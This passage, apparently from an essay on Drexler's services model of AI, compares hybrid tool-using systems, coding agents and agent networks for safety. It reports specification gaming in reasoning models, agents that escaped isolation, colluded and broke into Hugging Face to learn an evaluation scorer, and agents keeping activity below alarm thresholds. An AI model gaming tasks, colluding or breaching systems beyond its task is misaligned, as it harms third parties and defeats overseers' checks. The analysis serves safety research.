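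This forecast has mostly failed for general models. Code interpreters and web search became standard, but newer models still did much better than older ones on Humanity's Last Exam and on planning problems when working without tools. They also became much stronger at chess, although strong engines are free. The chess result is the weakest evidence, because developers probably did not train the models with access to an engine.

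The condition about optimisation pressures explains much of the failure. A developer who wanted to apply such pressure could train a system to minimise:

task errors + λ × internal computation + μ × tool use

Here λ and μ are penalty weights that the developer sets. If internal computation is penalized heavily and tool calls lightly, the system does best by calling the tool and gains nothing by using scarce capacity to learn the same job. But a general model learns to plan partly from mathematics, code and ordinary writing, which its developer wants it to learn anyway, so supplying a planner removes only one of the reasons it would acquire the skill.

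Small specialist models fit the claim better. AlphaGeometry's language model relied on its engine for all deduction, and one of the small language models in Harini and colleagues' chess experiments came to follow its engine whatever the task. This is evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned without the engine.

Withholding a tool also limits a general model less when the model can write programs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote its own path-finder for a maze game. A developer who removes the planner but leaves the code interpreter may only make planning slower.

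Hybrids partly keep the other benefit, that people can see which resources a system uses. Drexler suggested watching for requests that do not fit the job. A system that organises food production can reasonably call on services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help with making a poison should raise an alarm. This works well with narrow tools, since a call to a protein-structure predictor reveals a good deal about what the model is doing. Python, the general tool that has done most to extend general models, is one of the hardest to monitor because a call to it reveals almost nothing until somebody reads the program.

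### The same tools under different controllers

A fixed program controls AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. Gemini receives a prompt, returns text and does nothing more until the next prompt, much like Drexler's translator.

A coding agent may use the same proof assistant, Python interpreter and even general model, but the model's text now includes commands. The harness runs a command, which changes files or reaches another machine, and the model reads the result and chooses the next command, a loop that can continue for hours.

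FunSearch discards suggestions that score badly, whereas a bad command may delete a file or publish a password before anyone has checked it, and later commands build on the result. The number of calls does not explain this difference in risk, because FunSearch called its language model about a million times.

Safety depends on what the controller can act on as well as on whether it is a general model. InternGeometry also has a general model as its controller, but that model can act only on a geometry problem, so even bad choices could hardly do harm.

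| | AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve | InternGeometry | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | A fixed program | A general model | A general model |
| What the general model can do | Return text | Add a point or propose a fact | Run any command that its permissions allow |
| Length of its involvement | One prompt at a time | Up to 200 steps | Hours |
| What happens to a bad output | Lean or the evaluator usually rejects it | The geometry engine rejects it | It may take effect before anyone checks it |

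The fixed-program design has risks too. AlphaEvolve's evaluator runs code that a model wrote, so engineers have to isolate it from their other machines. A program can also earn a high score in a way its users did not want, as some of AlphaEvolve's programs did. But people can inspect the resulting program before they use it.

Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, or meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its setter did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports it in a wide variety of reasoning models, including models from every leading AI company. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, and models exploited flaws more often when they reasoned for longer. Standard countermeasures applied during use reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The results do not show whether models had learned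 particular tricks that their training rewarded or a general style of reasoning that leads to such tricks. In most of the test environments, at least one model rarely cheated, so the behaviour does not seem inevitable.

A controller that can act has more ways to game a task. The programming model that copied official solutions from GitHub needed web access to do so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a far more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

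This case also exposes a gap in the argument from bounded goals, because limiting an agent's goal does not limit the means it uses. Each agent had one exercise to complete, after which its run would end. METR found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Breaking into a company looked useful even for this short task, so the agents did not need long-term ambitions. Drexler's requirement that training should penalise side effects does address the means, but developers have to specify or recognise those effects, and an open environment has a great many of them.

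Long runs make the problem worse. If a model takes an unauthorised action in one step out of 10,000, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action is about 0.2% in a 20-step task and about 11% over 1,123 steps, the length of one of h1's successful proofs. The rate is invented, and real steps are not independent, since a model that has started to cheat will probably continue. In h1, most such actions would achieve little, because every finished proof has to pass a separate check. A developer whose agent works on the open internet has no equivalent check.

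### Can the parts check one another?

Drexler relied on rival systems to catch what a single untrustworthy system might hide. An obvious objection is that capable systems might cooperate against the people checking them. Drexler replied with a list of conditions that make such collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems take part |
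| The plan works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | The systems differ, and some have opposing objectives |
| They interact repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes a single decision, mostly out of sight of the others |

He thought good engineering would produce the conditions on the right without much effort. Developers would ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism. They would run fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems and give each copy only the information it needed.

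The July agents are a test of this list. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 took part in the attack. By Drexler's first condition, so many participants should have found it difficult to cooperate, but the other three conditions mostly favoured cooperation. The agents shared the aim of passing the evaluation, could read one another's messages over several days, and did not need everyone to join. The episode suggests that having many agents offers little protection when they want the same thing and can communicate.

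It counts more heavily against Drexler's view that the safe conditions arise naturally. Running many similar agents in parallel on similar exercises is a convenient way to evaluate a model. The design included isolation, but the isolation failed. His conditions may still be the right ones, but developers have to enforce them against systems that may try to get around them.

Hybrids have one safety advantage that Drexler's general argument does not mention. A proof assistant, or an evaluator that counts the points in a cap set, cannot collude with the system whose work it checks, because it has no objective to share with that system. Where an exact checker exists, it is a better safeguard than a second general model acting as a critic. However, it tests only the statement or score that people gave it, and the controller must not be able to alter the checker.

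### The patchwork hypothesis

Drexler worried that unintended agents could emerge from linked services. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a related possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their patchwork hypothesis is that a group of limited agents may reach general ability before any single agent does.

Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the summary. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone.

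The argument is mainly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers create specialised agents to serve them. Progress would then consist largely of better ways to send each job to the right agent. A harness can also make an agent a specialist, because instructions and tools that help in one field may hinder work in another.

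This revives much of the services picture, in which generality comes from dividing labour among components and coordination is a separate function. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent and also revive his claim about safety. They suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because a regulator cannot easily read the reasoning inside one large model but can see transactions between agents, require each agent to have a registered owner, and halt activity when something looks wrong.

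But the two views differ about who is in charge. Drexler imagined developers combining services for purposes that people chose. A patchwork could form on its own, as agents find one another, buy each other's skills and take on work that nobody has seen as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network that sets its own objectives and hires people for narrow jobs, such as physical tasks, which would put people in the role of the bounded services.

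They describe several risks that follow from this:

- Nobody may notice when the network becomes generally capable, because there is no single system to test. They suggest tracking which problems groups of agents can solve that no member can solve alone.
- The change could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for coordinating existing agents.
- When harm results from many small decisions, it is hard to establish which agent, or which owner, was responsible.
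- Agents could collude without exchanging a message. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market.
- Safety checks cost money and time, so careful agents may lose business to reckless ones unless customers can tell them apart.

The paper proposes four layers of defence for a future network of agents: rules built into the market where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. It does not test them. It also warns that agents may learn to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold that triggers an alarm, and recommends that overseers keep some triggers secret.

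Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one model, which could help them coordinate and reduce conflict between them. But Drexler lists similar histories and objectives among the factors that make collusion easier. A network of copies would therefore be more capable, and its agents would be less reliable checks on one another. It would also be a weak example of a patchwork, since copies of one model have the same basic skills and differ mainly in their tools and instructions.

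Hybrids give the hypothesis mixed support. The Virtual Lab, whose agents take different scientific roles, resembles a small patchwork. In mathematics, however, a single general model connected to Lean did as well as more elaborate systems. Similarly, one general model with search, a document reader and a code interpreter could probably write the financial report.

### Would developers choose the safer design?

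Even if single agents can do the work, developers could still choose to build organisations of task-focused agents. Drexler argued in 2023 that a powerful single agent is riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of this kind, and he knew of no persuasive argument that the single agent would be more valuable or safer. People can direct, monitor and upgrade the organisation's separate parts, and he expected milder failures because each part has a small, limited goal. He expected the greatest threat to come from people who misuse AI.

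The main objection is that somebody will build single agents anyway because they are profitable. A pool of services may supply everything a productive economy needs, but a person who wants more money would value an agent that earns it indefinitely without supervision. Military rivals have a similar incentive. If one side's systems can observe, decide and act faster, the other side must automate to the same degree or lose. An organisation that passes each decision between several components, with a person approving the result, will usually be slower than one model with access to all the information. A thirty-second delay would be trivial when a company is designing a bridge, but it could be decisive during a cyberattack.

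Defenders of the modular design reply that engineers in dangerous fields will not accept a system that keeps changing after its tests, because it would no longer be the system they approved. They add that armies may prefer many cheap drones to one highly capable machine. The first reply is a good argument against agents that modify themselves, but a single general agent doesn't have to do that. A fixed general model with a long memory and wide permissions would stay the same after testing and could still act faster than a committee.

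Results from theorem proving support the economic half of the objection. Drexler compared an organisation with an *equally capable* single agent, but the two may not be equally capable at the same cost. On open Erdős problems, the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, which uses one general model, succeeded about as often as the full system and cost less, so a company that cared only about proofs would choose the basic version.

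That choice did not require an open-ended goal, however, because the basic version's job ends when Lean accepts the proof. Using one model for most of the work is cheaper, at least in this field, and developers can keep that saving while assigning the model its tasks, restricting it to a short list of permitted actions, and using a checker it cannot change. These limits are much harder to set for work such as running a company, where nobody can list in advance every action the job will need.
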